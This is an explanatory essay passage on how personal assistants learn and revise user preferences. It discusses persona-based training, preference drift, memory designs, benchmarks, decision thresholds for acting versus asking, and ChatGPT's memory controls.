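A company could also learn what a population prefers without watching real users. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, February 2026) used 1,000 invented adults, based on US census statistics, to train an assistant that offers help unprompted. GPT-4.1 wrote a week of activities for each one and simulated that person's reactions to offers of help. This produced about 100,000 examples, sorted by what the reaction concerned, such as timing, the amount of control the person wanted to keep, or the tone of the message.

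The assistant, a version of Llama 3.2 small enough to run on a phone, first learned from all 1,000 people. It then adapted to each user by shifting its internal numbers in response to feedback, much as UPSHIFT does, but with a separate shift for each kind of preference. The researchers measured how often its decision to speak or stay silent matched what the simulated user wanted:

| Version of the assistant | Correct timing |
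|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.0% |
| Trained on the preferred responses only | 39.3% |
| Trained on responses and kinds of preference | 81.7% |
| Also adapted to each user | 87.5% |

Almost all of the improvement came from the population data. In situations that were not in the assistant's training, adapting to the user had no statistically clear effect on timing or quality ratings. Increasing the population from 100 to 1,000 personas brought no further gain, probably because the additional personas repeated the same preferences.

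It's unclear which population the assistant learned about. Its timing was right 87.5% of the time when GPT-4.1 played the users, 54.6% when Claude Sonnet 4 did, and 40.4% when Llama 3.1 70B did, so it had partly learned how GPT-4.1 simulates people. The invented schedules were also unusual, with work making up 24% of activities, compared with 6.5% in a survey of how comparable Americans spend their time.

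Xuan and colleagues then showed 34 real people pairs of responses to everyday situations. The participants preferred the personalised assistant's response 62% of the time. But the researchers had prepared all the pairs in advance, so nobody saw a response fitted to their own preferences. This suggests that training on invented people can produce responses that real people tend to like, which is useful for a new user, but it isn't evidence of personalisation. In a second study, the same participants rated an assistant that adapted to their feedback higher on trust, comfort, satisfaction and other measures than one that didn't. The study had three groups of about eleven people, which was too few to show that the difference was real.

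### New users and unusual users

During the cold start, other people's choices are often the assistant's best guide. Eldagla and colleagues' shared direction predicted the choices of people outside its training data 2.9 points better than the pretrained model did, the same advantage as for people in its training data. Fitting personal weights too early can lose this advantage. In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, on simulated users with very diverse tastes, PReF predicted 94.4% of the choices of users in its training data but only 81.1% for new users. A single shared model predicted 90.5% of new users' choices without using any information about those users, and VRF predicted 95.1%.

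The difference may come from how each method estimates a new user's weights when there is little evidence. PReF pulls them towards zero, which amounts to assuming the user is indifferent, while VRF pulls them towards patterns found in other users. On PRISM, VRF's lead over the best competing method was largest, at 1.9 points, when it had only one comparison from the new user.

Other people's choices are less useful for predicting the preferences of users with unusual tastes, and average accuracy can hide this. If 90% of users prefer short replies, a model that always picks the short one will score 90% overall but be wrong every time for the other 10%. The average in Eldagla and colleagues' result could also hide differences between users. If personal weights had improved predictions by 10 points for two of the 200 users, average accuracy would have risen by only 0.1 points, too little to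 notice. Researchers should therefore report how accuracy varies between users, particularly for those who disagree most with the majority.

A model's design can also prevent it from representing minority tastes. LoRe's weights cannot be negative, so with a single shared direction it cannot represent someone who dislikes what the others like. On the invented users with opposing tastes, LoRe was right 51% of the time with one direction, while Eldagla and colleagues' method, which allows negative weights, was right 89% of the time. LoRe matched that accuracy once it had two directions. In training, LoRe gives each user the same influence regardless of how many comparisons she has made, while the other method counts every comparison equally, so the users with the most comparisons influence the shared direction most.

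Popularity bias harms unusual options in a similar way. Suppose 600 travellers stayed at a chain hotel and 420 liked it, while five stayed at a small guesthouse and all five liked it. An assistant that counts satisfied guests will always suggest the chain. If it instead estimates the share of guests who liked each place, and adds ten imaginary guests to each at a typical 70% approval rate, the guesthouse scores 80% and the chain 70%. This helps the guesthouse only once somebody has stayed there, and it doesn't show whether those five guests were like Ines.

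### Guessing from group membership

When an assistant has no choices to compare, it may fall back on a user's age, sex or nationality. Suppose 60% of older travellers and 50% of younger ones prefer aisle seats. An assistant that gives every older traveller an aisle seat will be wrong for 40% of them. The assistant would do better to treat the group average as a starting point. If each average counts as much as ten choices, and a traveller then takes the aisle only twice in ten flights, the estimate is 40% if she is older and 35% if she is younger. The gap between the two estimates has halved, and it keeps shrinking with every flight.

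That works only if the user gets to make choices that could prove the assistant wrong. If it books an aisle seat for her without showing her the alternatives, its first guess may go uncorrected for years. A wrong guess based on similar users can also insult people in a way that an ordinary mistake does not, as when an assistant assumes that an older user can't manage an app.

A model trained on invented users can learn stereotypes even if nobody asks real users their age. Singh and colleagues built their invented users from age, location and gender. They illustrate how they varied the replies with the example of someone learning to cook. A YouTube video might suit a younger, more tech-savvy person, while a recipe book or a class might suit an older one. A model trained on such examples could learn to recommend books to anyone whose choices make her seem old. Singh and colleagues recruited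 real participants evenly across genders and continents, but an overall win rate doesn't show whether the model served people whose preferences are unusual for their group. Researchers could check this by comparing how well the model serves older participants who prefer videos with how well it serves those who prefer books.

### Other people's data and fake users

Learning from other people requires sharing information about them. In Lashkari and colleagues' system, an agent that needed help described its user's message to other people's agents, and each answer revealed something about how another person handled their mail. A central program avoids this exchange between agents but has to store everyone's records.

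Publishing only averages doesn't fully protect people's privacy. Suppose Ines's assistant tells her that three of her five colleagues accepted an upgrade, and the number rises to four just after João books a flight. She can then tell that João accepted one. The risk is greatest in small groups, which are also where the most similar users tend to be, so an assistant should not draw on a group this small without its members' consent. Xuan and colleagues avoid much of the problem by training on invented people and keeping each user's adjustments on her own device. Their assistant never learns from real users with similar tastes, so it loses some accuracy.

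Some users in the data may also be fake. A hotel owner could create accounts that copy popular choices so that they resemble many real travellers, then use them to praise the hotel. In the night-train example, João's and Marta's ratings led to a prediction of 2.5 for Ines. If a train company adds ten fake accounts, each with a similarity of 0.6 to Ines and a rating 1.5 points above that account's average, the prediction rises to 4.6. Eldagla and colleagues warn of a related attack, in which someone tampers with a dataset to make it seem to contain individual preferences, so that a company builds a personalised system that doesn't serve its users.

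Lashkari and colleagues' trust values would offer some protection, because a peer loses trust when its advice proves wrong. But a dishonest agent could give good advice about newsletters for months and then recommend one expensive booking. Keeping separate trust values for each class of situation helps, since trust earned on newsletters would not carry over to travel. An assistant can also limit how much any set of new or near-identical accounts contributes to a prediction. If the ten fake accounts together counted as one, the prediction for the night train would be 3.3, still below Ines's average, so the assistant would probably keep looking for a flight.

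## Telling a changed preference from noise, context and error

Ines has taken aisle seats on ten flights, and her profile records that she prefers them. On the eleventh flight she takes a window seat. There are four possible explanations:

- **A slip.** She still prefers the aisle but tapped the wrong seat.
- **A special circumstance.** She still prefers the aisle, but something about this trip outweighed that. It might be an overnight flight on which she wants to sleep against the wall.
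- **A changed preference**, also called preference drift. She used to prefer the aisle and now prefers the window.
- **A wrong profile.** She never preferred the aisle. Perhaps her employer's booking tool assigned those ten seats.

The window seat fits all four, so the assistant needs other evidence to separate them:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | What to do with the profile |
|---|---|---|
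| Slip | She corrects the booking, or goes back to the aisle on the next similar trip | Keep the entry |
| Special circumstance | She takes the aisle on ordinary trips and the window on overnight ones | Keep the entry and add the exception |
| Changed preference | She takes window seats on ordinary trips from now on | Replace the entry |
| Wrong profile | She takes window seats from now on, and something else explains the old aisle seats | Delete the entry and check others that rest on the same evidence |

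The last two explanations predict the same future choices, so the assistant has to look back at how Ines got her aisle seats. Suppose people choose the seat they prefer nine times out of ten. Each aisle seat she freely chose then divides the odds of a wrong profile by nine, so three such choices reduce an even chance of a wrong profile to 1 in 730. If the booking tool assigned the seats on all ten flights, those flights don't change the odds. An assistant can make this check only if it has kept the evidence behind the entry.

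### How much one window seat should count

Suppose the old bookings were free choices, so the profile was right at the time. That leaves three hypotheses, with slips counted under "no change". The assistant gives each one a prior probability and updates it with Bayes' rule, as in the earlier example of direct and early flights:

| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of a window seat | After the first window seat | After a second, on an ordinary trip |
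|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 80% | 0.1 | 37% | 14% |
| Special circumstance | 15% | 0.6 | 42% | 16% |
| Changed preference | 5% | 0.9 | 21% | 70% |

For a changed preference, the first update is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.80 \times 0.1 + 0.15 \times 0.6 + 0.05 \times 0.9} = 0.21$$

After Ines chooses one window seat, it is four times as likely as before that her preference has changed, but the assistant should still be 79% sure that she prefers the aisle. Her second window seat is much stronger evidence of a change because nothing about the trip explains it. If the first one was an exception, she still prefers the aisle, and the chance that she would choose another window seat on an ordinary trip is only 0.1.

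If she had gone back to an aisle seat on the second trip, the probability that her preference had changed would have dropped to 3%. The first window seat could still have been a slip (46%) or an exception (51%), and only another overnight flight would help distinguish the two.

These results depend on the 5% prior, and few studies measure how often everyday preferences change. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants described something new they planned to do, rated six preferences it might affect, and rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5% of 470 such events, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Any one of the six preferences therefore had a roughly 6% to 15% chance of moving that much, not counting cases where only one rating or all six moved. Some of the movement may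 come from inconsistent rating, which a comparison with periods without an event would show.

An assistant could therefore raise its prior for a changed preference when it knows about a relevant event. If Ines has just changed jobs and the assistant raises that prior to 15% by lowering the prior for "no change", the first window seat brings the probability of a changed preference to 46% instead of 21%.

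### Deleting the oldest choices

Many assistants don't calculate these probabilities and instead let old evidence lose its influence. The crudest way is to learn only from a window of recent examples, as Carnegie Mellon's calendar assistant CAP did. *Experience With a Learning Personal Assistant* (Mitchell, Caruana and colleagues, 1994) described how CAP predicted details of a new meeting, such as its length and location. CAP learned decision trees, which sort meetings by a series of questions about, for example, who is attending. It converted the trees into rules that users could read, and learned new rules every night from recent meetings.

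CAP's accuracy went up and down as the assistant gained experience, with low points around the start of a new semester, when its academic users' timetables changed.

A window adapts only as fast as new examples replace old ones. If it holds 150 meetings and the user has ten a week, meetings from the new semester become the majority only in the eighth week. A shorter window would adapt faster but leave fewer examples for each rule, so more rules would fit coincidences in the data.

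Deleting old examples also erases seasonal habits. If Ines takes a window seat every February to see the mountains on her way to ski, an assistant that keeps only six months of examples will have deleted last year's choice by the time she books again. An academic's autumn timetable may likewise resemble the previous autumn's more than the summer's.

### Giving recent choices more weight

An assistant can instead keep every choice but let its weight shrink with age. Let $x_k$ be 1 if Ines took the aisle $k$ flights ago and 0 if she took the window. Her weighted share of aisle seats is

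$$\frac{\sum_k \lambda^k x_k}{\sum_k \lambda^k}$$

where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a single window seat after ten aisle seats lowers her share from 100% to 50%, so the assistant is chasing noise. With $\lambda = 0.9$ the share falls only to 85%, but if her preference really has changed, it takes five window seats in a row to bring the share below half. No value of $\lambda$ avoids both problems.

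Confidence in different kinds of preference can decay at different rates. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) sorts what an assistant learns into stable preferences, preferences tied to a context such as a project, and passing goals. Without new evidence, confidence in an entry after $t$ days is proportional to $e^{-\gamma t}$, where $\gamma$ is 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5 depending on the type. Confidence therefore halves in about 69 days, 7 days or 33 hours, before a learned adjustment is applied. When the researchers let the system learn the three rates, the rates drifted towards a single value, and the system tracked fewer real changes in preference.

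Even the slowest of these rates is too fast for an annual habit, because it leaves less than 3% of the original confidence a year after the ski trip. For a habit like this, the assistant should measure time in ski trips instead of days.

Hossain and colleagues compared several kinds of memory on simulated conversations. Some contained real changes of preference, and others contained sarcasm, typing errors or weak hints that the assistant should not have treated as changes:

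| Memory | Real changes followed | False changes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 73.4% | 31.5% |
| Fixed summary | 62.8% | 25.4% |
| Retrieval that favours recent statements | 85.7% | 41.2% |
| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 8.9% |

Favouring recent statements caught the most real changes, but it would make many false updates for a user whose preferences rarely change. Suppose 100 of Ines's remarks seem to contradict her profile and 20 reflect real changes. At these rates, an assistant that favours recent statements would make 17 correct updates and 33 false ones, while CAPTURE would make about 17 correct updates and 7 false ones. CAPTURE was trained on conversations from the same generator as the test conversations, though with different users and topics, so its advantage may be smaller with real people.

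### Looking for the moment of change

Change-point detection treats the record as a series of periods, each with its own preference, and looks for the dates that separate them. In a simple version, the assistant compares the hypothesis that Ines has preferred the aisle throughout with the hypothesis that she switched to the window before a particular flight. If people choose their preferred seat nine times out of ten, each window seat she chooses from that flight on multiplies the odds that she switched by nine, and each aisle seat divides them by nine.

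Suppose the chance of her preference switching before any flight is 1%. (At 5%, someone who flies twice a month would switch more than once a year on average.) After two window seats in a row, the odds that she switched just before the first are 81 to 99, slightly worse than even. After three, they are about 7 to 1 in favour. The assistant can then base its estimate on the flights since the switch and give them full weight, without waiting for older flights to count for less.

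This works well for frequent choices and sudden changes. But Ines may book only one family holiday a year, so observing three would take three years. A gradual change has no single date, so if someone moves slowly from cheap hotels to comfortable ones, the date on which they eventually cross a threshold means little. A habit that depends on context can look like a series of changes, as when Ines alternates between overnight and daytime flights.

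A threshold for detecting a changed preference that is safe for one preference can be too low for a whole profile, because tracking more preferences produces more false alarms. A person who prefers the aisle will pick two window seats in a row 1% of the time, so an assistant that tracks 100 such preferences should expect about one false alarm after seeing two new choices for each.

When a new statement contradicts an entry, CAPTURE can keep the entry, revise it, restrict it to certain situations, add a new one, or ask the user. It can also "quarantine" an uncertain claim so that it has no influence on replies. If nothing confirms the claim within about 14 days, the system removes it.

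Fourteen days may be enough for someone who talks to an assistant daily, but Ines flies about every two weeks. The quarantine on her first window-seat choice could end just before she makes the second, and the assistant would treat each one as an exception for years. It would be better to keep the claim in quarantine until she has made a few comparable bookings, however long that takes.

### Keeping old entries with their dates

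Another option is to keep both preferences and record when each one held. Ines's profile could contain "aisle seats, January 2024 to June 2026" and "window seats, since June 2026", and the assistant would follow the newer entry. If she switches back, or if it turns out she chose window seats only because of a run of overnight flights, the assistant can restore the old entry instead of relearning it.

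But something has to prompt the new entry, and people often mention an event without saying what it changed. Li and colleagues built the simulated part of HorizonBench around this problem. In one case, a user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and then prefers direct advice, but she doesn't mention the new preference when she discusses her promotion. The benchmark has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversations. Models choose the best of five replies, and when a preference has changed, one of the wrong replies fits the old preference.

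The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% correctly. For all 25 models, more than a quarter of the wrong answers fit the old preference, which is the share expected if wrong answers were evenly spread. Selecting only recent parts of the history lowered every model's accuracy. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised the accuracy of two of the newest models by 11 to 22 points, so recognising that a change had happened was a large part of the difficulty.

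However, keeping the old preference is sometimes reasonable. In the human study, most events did not produce changes as large as those Li and colleagues were looking for, and only some of the simulated histories show the new preference after the event. When a history doesn't show it, a careful assistant might keep the old preference or ask the user. The benchmark also includes only questions that five models got wrong without the history, which removes the easier ones and lowers the scores.

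Dates on memory entries help only if the assistant uses them during retrieval. A search for similar wording can return an old preference for aisle seats and miss the entry that replaced it. The software should follow the link from each old entry to its successor before it passes anything to the model.

### Four years of orders, a fifth of them misleading

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VitaBench 2.0*, published in May, put noise and change in the same histories. Agents order food, book travel and arrange outings for 56 invented users, whose records cover 4.3 years on average. About 20% of the recorded behaviour is noise of five kinds:

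- conversation or browsing that has nothing to do with buying
- searches without a clear aim
- orders for other people
- impulses and short-lived interests
- cancellations and repeated submissions

An order for someone else is a special circumstance, and a repeated submission is often a mistake. Short-lived interests are harder to classify because, on the day they start, they look exactly like a lasting change in preference.

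Each user's preferences change 48 times on average. Some changes are explicit, as when a user says that fruit teas have become too sweet and asks for watermelon flavour from now on. Others leave no clear trace, such as when a preference ends with a pregnancy. About 36 of the 48 changes add a preference, 7.5 delete one and 4.8 modify one. An agent that only added preferences would therefore handle three quarters of the changes correctly.

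The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 50.3% of tasks when given the whole history, 45.4% with a summary that it rewrote after each batch of new records, and 43.0% with passages retrieved by similarity. Stronger models have come out since.

One user's case shows why the rewritten summary can have an advantage. She switched from spicy food to light Cantonese dishes in March and stopped eating pork late that year. The summary recorded both changes. But when she craved a dessert that September, the similarity search's top result was a spicy Sichuan order from four years earlier. Over her 20 tasks, the summary scored an average of 0.18 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap for Claude Opus 4.6 across all users was much smaller, at 2.4 points.

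Under the instructions for writing the summary, the model must update old preferences that contradict new interactions, and it doesn't have to wait for a second sign of change. One order for a friend could overwrite a preference supported by years of orders. Because the new summary replaces the old one, the evidence for the original preference would also be lost.

The overall scores are a poor measure of how well agents detect changes. Even when Chen and colleagues supplied the user's true preferences for each task, the DeepSeek models scored 52.7% and the Claude models 51.2%. Roughly half the tasks therefore failed for reasons other than poor preference tracking.

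### Interests that fade within a month

The designers of a simulation decide when its users change. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, August 2026) instead started from more than a million records of real social-media use by 200 users over 30 days, and followed 1,554 sustained interests. Users kept returning to 77% of them, while 13% faded, 8% grew into a new focus, and 1% were short bursts. An assistant that assumed nothing would change would be right about most of these interests, so it's easy to overlook the ones that did change.

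The researchers then tested whether models stop using a short-term interest once it has expired. Someone who has been planning a cruise, for example, may no longer want every answer to mention cruises. One test asked for a reply to a question, and the other for a ranking of social-media posts before and after the interest expired. These are GPT-5.5's scores out of 100:

| What the model receives | Replies | Rankings |
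|---|---|---|
| Notes that it wrote and revised itself | 80 | 46 |
| The full history | 73 | 56 |
| Dated facts retrieved by Mem0 | 57 | 58 |

With Mem0, the model relied on an outdated preference in 51% of replies, compared with 26% when it used its own notes. Mem0's facts have dates, but the dates alone did not stop the model from using outdated facts. Coding agents that searched the history themselves relied on outdated preferences in 37% to 40% of replies. They could find the evidence but often didn't check whether it still applied.

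The rankings were almost reversed. Notes leave out exact details that a ranking may depend on, but Mem0 also condenses the history, so this can't be the whole explanation. A company that tested memory on only one of the two tasks could pick the wrong one for the other task.

To protect privacy, the dataset behind these tests builds each user's history by drawing events from a pool of about ten real people with similar interests. An interest may therefore seem to fade because the sampling drew fewer events from the person who had it. The platform may also have stopped showing the topic, leaving the user nothing to click on.

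Thirty days is also too short to distinguish a lost interest from a pause. If Ines reads about ski resorts in January and stops in February, a month of records makes it look as if she has lost interest, but she may start again next winter. The test covers interests that expire, so it doesn't show how well an assistant would notice that someone who preferred aisle seats for years now prefers the window.

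## When to act, when to ask, and how users correct the assistant

Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that Ines wants the 10:05 flight to Lisbon. It could buy the ticket, show her the flight and wait for approval, or stay silent and let her book. The best option depends on the consequences of a mistake as well as its probability, because a wrong ticket may cost her €200, while a wrong suggestion takes a few seconds to reject.

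*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gives a rule for choosing whether to act, ask or do nothing. Horvitz developed it for LookOut, a Microsoft program that read the email on the user's screen and offered to put meetings in the calendar. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted this, then chose between opening the calendar, asking first and doing nothing. It chose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

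### Thresholds for acting and suggesting

Suppose the outcomes for Ines's flight have these utilities:

| | The flight is right | The flight is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Buy it | 1 | −4 |
| Suggest it | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Stay silent | 0 | 0 |

If $p$ is the probability that the flight is right, the expected utilities are

$$\text{buy: } p - 4(1-p) = 5p - 4 \qquad \text{suggest: } 0.8p - 0.2(1-p) = p - 0.2 \qquad \text{stay silent: } 0$$

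Suggesting is better than staying silent when $p$ is above 20%. Buying is better than suggesting when $5p - 4 > p - 0.2$, which means $p$ is above 95%. At 90%, the assistant should show Ines the flight rather than buy it.

If Ines can cancel easily, the loss from a wrong purchase might be only 1. Buying is then worth $2p - 1$, which is better than suggesting when $p$ is above 80%. The assistant can now buy the ticket at 90%, even though it has no new information about her.

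The threshold for acting depends on how acting compares with suggesting:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{\text{extra cost of a wrong purchase}}{\text{extra benefit of a right purchase}} = \frac{4 - 0.2}{1 - 0.8} = 19$$

To buy without asking, the assistant must be right at least 19 times for each time it is wrong. This threshold rises when suggestions are easier to approve. If Ines could approve with one tap, a right suggestion might be worth 0.95, and the assistant should buy without asking only if its chance of being right is above 98.7%.

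Horvitz pointed out that these utilities change with the situation. An unwanted window is more annoying to someone concentrating on other work, which raises the threshold for acting. Someone in a hurry loses more if the program does nothing, which lowers the threshold. LookOut's users could enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly, as Maes and Kozierok's users did with "tell-me" and "do-it" in 1993. A threshold implies a set of utilities, so if Ines sets her threshold for buying tickets at 99% and the other values stay the same, she is treating a wrong ticket as a loss of 20.

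An assistant can also do part of the job. When LookOut couldn't identify the exact time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. For Ines, an assistant could reserve the flight without paying.

### When the confidence is wrong

The rule works only if the assistant's confidence is calibrated, meaning that when it is 96% confident in a flight, it is right 96% of the time. If it is right only 80% of the time, it still buys those flights, for an average utility of 0, when suggesting them would have averaged 0.6. Too little confidence does less damage in this example. An assistant that is right 99% of the time but reports 90% confidence suggests flights instead of buying them, for an average utility of 0.79 instead of 0.95.

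Calibration on average isn't enough either. Suppose the assistant handles nine meetings for every flight, and is right about 98% of the meetings and 78% of the flights. Its overall accuracy is 96%, so if it reports 96% confidence on every task, it looks perfectly calibrated. But at 78% accuracy, buying flights has an expected utility of −0.1, which is worse than doing nothing.

Checking calibration at high confidence takes a lot of data. In 100 purchases, an assistant that is right 95% of the time makes about five mistakes and one that is right 90% of the time makes about ten, so eight mistakes would be consistent with either rate. Ines flies twice a month, so she would take about four years to reach 100 flights. Until then, the assistant can use other users' results, or only make suggestions while recording what it would have done. LookOut had a setting similar to the second option, which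 showed a red check mark on its icon whenever it would have stepped in.

### What a question is worth

A question is worth asking if the answer could lead to a better decision. Its value is

$$\text{value}(q) = \sum_z P(z)\,\max_a E[u(a) \mid z] \;-\; \max_a E[u(a)]$$

where $z$ runs over the possible answers and $a$ over the things the assistant could do. The first term is what the assistant expects to achieve if it hears the answer before choosing, and the second is what it expects from its best move now. It should ask if the difference is larger than the cost to the user of reading and answering.

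Suppose the assistant is 80% sure which of two flights Ines wants. Its best option without asking her is to make a suggestion, which is worth 0.6. A reliable answer from her would let it buy the right ticket, which is worth 1, so the answer adds 0.4. If the assistant were already 99% sure, the answer would add only 0.05.

Some assistants ask the question that would reduce their uncertainty most, which can waste the user's time. Suppose an assistant has no idea whether Ines prefers the window or the aisle, and only middle seats are left. Asking her would remove a lot of uncertainty, but her answer wouldn't change this booking.

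Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built this calculation into a language-model assistant, REVOIR. It works like this:

1. A language model proposes several interpretations of the request and weights them by how well they fit the conversation.
2. It drafts several possible questions.
3. For each question, it simulates the user's answers, updates the weights, and estimates how good its response would then be.
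4. It subtracts the cost of the exchange and asks only if the result beats acting now.

One test used ADAPT, a simulated kitchen where the assistant cooks for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, compared with about 44% for a model that earlier researchers had trained to ask questions, and it used roughly a fifth as many questions. It also scored about six percentage points higher than an assistant that always asked. That lead probably came from the examples of other users' preferences in REVOIR's input. Without them, REVOIR only matched the assistant that always asked, though it asked an eleventh as many questions.

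In a second test, on ambiguous factual questions, a version that maximised the reduction in uncertainty gave answers of similar quality but asked more questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues then let the simulated user correct a wrong answer afterwards. REVOIR asked less and needed fewer questions and corrections in total than the other methods. The flight example shows why asking is worth less when a mistake does less harm. At 96% confidence, an answer from Ines is worth 0.2 if the penalty for a wrong ticket is 4, but only 0.08 if the penalty is 1.

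Ordinary reasoning models didn't make this trade-off well. When given more time to reason, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions and apparently spent the extra effort polishing an answer to its first interpretation.

All the users in these tests were simulated, so they didn't get tired of questions. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that a question can be useful because its answer makes a later question useful. The answer to "Is this trip for work?" may not change which hotel the assistant would pick, but if Ines says no, the assistant has reason to ask who is coming with her.

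### The burden of answering

The form of a question affects how much effort it takes to answer. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) used videos of an assistive robot to compare ways for people to tell it how to behave. Comparing every pair of settings would have taken 153 comparisons, and the researchers stopped participants after 30 minutes to prevent exhaustion. Comparing every pair of $m$ options takes $m(m-1)/2$ comparisons, which quickly becomes impractical as $m$ grows. When participants instead described their wishes in their own words, they used 73 words on average and rated the task as much less demanding.

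A question about a lasting preference can justify more effort than a question about one booking. If the answer improves each of Ines's next twenty trips by 0.05, the total gain is 1. The question only helps if she knows the answer, and Saracay and colleagues found that shoppers often needed examples or an explanation before they had a view.

### Questions can make people less careful

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested what happens after the user answers. They gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock that had to be installed within a week. Half the participants first answered two questions, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves. Everyone then judged three prepared responses, two of which broke a stated requirement. For example, a faulty response might recommend a lock that buyers could install themselves but that would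 take two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted correct responses unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted faulty responses unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions were also more satisfied. Some of their extra acceptance was reasonable, since the assistant's responses matched their stated wishes, while the other group got responses based on randomly chosen ones. But those who answered questions pointed out only 23% of errors on the topics they had been asked about, compared with 37% on the other topic. A better match with their tastes can't easily explain why they overlooked a missed deadline. They may have assumed that the assistant had dealt with any topic it had asked about.

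This matters for the thresholds, because a wrong suggestion costs only 0.2 if Ines notices that it is wrong. If she accepted 52% of wrong suggestions, and each of those cost as much as a wrong purchase, the average cost would be

$$0.48 \times 0.2 + 0.52 \times 4 \approx 2.2$$

The assistant should then stay silent below 73% confidence instead of 20%. The threshold for buying would fall from 95% to 90%, because her approval would be a weaker safeguard. A better response is for the assistant to check every stated requirement before suggesting anything and list the results next to the suggestion. The 52% may also be too high for real bookings, since participants in the experiment lost nothing by accepting a bad lock.

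### "Not that hotel"

Ines asks for a room in Lisbon, and the assistant books a hotel from the chain where she usually stays. She replies, "Not that hotel." An edited email would show what she wanted instead, but this reply only rules something out. The mistake could be at any of four levels:

| Level | What might be wrong | What the assistant should change |
|---|---|---|
| The act | She likes the chain, but this hotel is noisy | The booking |
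| The stored preference | She no longer likes the chain | The entry in her profile |
| Its scope | She likes the chain for work, and this is a holiday | The situations in which the entry applies |
| The way it infers | Her employer picked those hotels, and the assistant counted them as her choices | How it reads such bookings, and every entry based on them |

The assistant should change the booking straight away, because Ines's reply is clear about that. If it does nothing else, she may have to make the same correction next month. But if it deletes the preference and only this hotel was the problem, it loses accurate information about what she likes. It can instead mark the preference as disputed and check who made the earlier bookings, without any effort from Ines. If the answer is still unclear, it can ask, "Is it this hotel or the whole chain?"

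Several corrections together can reveal a faulty inference. Suppose Ines rejects a hotel, then an airline, then a seat, and the assistant had inferred all three preferences from bookings in her employer's travel tool. One mistake about what those bookings meant is more likely than three separate changes of taste. The assistant should recheck everything it learned from the tool, including preferences she hasn't corrected.

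### How an error stays in a summary

Correcting the original entry may not be enough. Suppose the assistant's reasoning went through these stages:

1. Ines's travel records show eight stays with the chain, all arranged by her employer.
2. The assistant stores "prefers this hotel chain".
3. A later summary says "likes predictable, businesslike places".
4. When she asks for a restaurant for her parents' anniversary, the assistant suggests one in an office district.

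Ines deletes the entry about the hotel chain, but a sentence based on it remains in the assistant's summary. Searching the summary for the chain's name won't find that sentence, because the summary doesn't mention hotels. If the assistant writes its next summary from the old one plus her new records, it will keep the sentence, although nothing supports it any more. If it starts again from the original records, it will find her eight stays at the chain and infer the same preference again.

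To prevent both problems, the assistant needs to link each statement to its evidence, so that when an entry is withdrawn, it rechecks everything derived from that entry. It also needs to store the correction itself, such as "her employer chose these hotels", and use it whenever it rebuilds the profile.

Summaries can also record something temporary as a lasting trait. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) found that ChatGPT had stored passing symptoms as continuing conditions. One entry, with details altered for privacy, describes a user with "a persistent dry cough". Someone who once asked about a cough would have to find that entry to correct it.

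### The makers' controls

ChatGPT's controls affect different parts of this chain. On the summary page, users can correct or add information and say which topics ChatGPT should bring up and when. The Sources feature shows material that contributed to a personalised answer, such as an old chat, a saved memory or a connected email. Users can correct or delete some of it, or mark it as irrelevant. Ines could use Sources to trace the hotel suggestion, although OpenAI's *Memory FAQ* warns that it may not show every factor.

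According to the same page, "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to something less often but does not delete the original source. Deleting the memory and switching it off removes what ChatGPT remembered but leaves past chats in place.

Some users prefer an exact list of saved memories to a summary. In a discussion on OpenAI's forum, *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user described using saved memories as explicit settings and found the new summary disruptive.

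### Who decides what ChatGPT remembers

Two studies examined memories in chat histories that users had donated to researchers. Both searched the message just before each memory update for words such as "remember", "save" or "forget".

| | Dash and colleagues | Zaman and Hoque |
|---|---|---|
| Published | February 2026 | September 2026 |
| Where users lived | Mostly Europe and the US | India, Nigeria, Brazil, Pakistan |
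| Users with memories | 65 of 80 | 766 of 1,057 |
| Memory updates | 2,050 | 7,051 |
| Without a detected request | 96% | 95.36% |

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues also found that 84% of the memories were directly grounded in what the user had said, even though nobody had asked for them to be saved.

The two percentages are close despite the different countries, but both studies used the same method and could have the same errors. A keyword search misses "keep in mind that I'm vegetarian" and can count "do you remember the news?" as a command. Zaman and Hoque adjusted their search to allow for spelling mistakes and several languages, and to exclude casual questions like that one. Their participants also had to know how to export their data, so they may have been more technically skilled than most users. Users may still welcome a memory they didn't request. Ines,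 for example, may be glad that the assistant noted her hand luggage unprompted.

Both studies cover ChatGPT's older saved memories. The share of requested memories matters less in the current system, which doesn't wait for requests. Zaman and Hoque report that ChatGPT no longer shows individual entries by default, and that its data export no longer seems to include them. That would make it hard to repeat these studies on the new system.

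### What assistants retain and what they show

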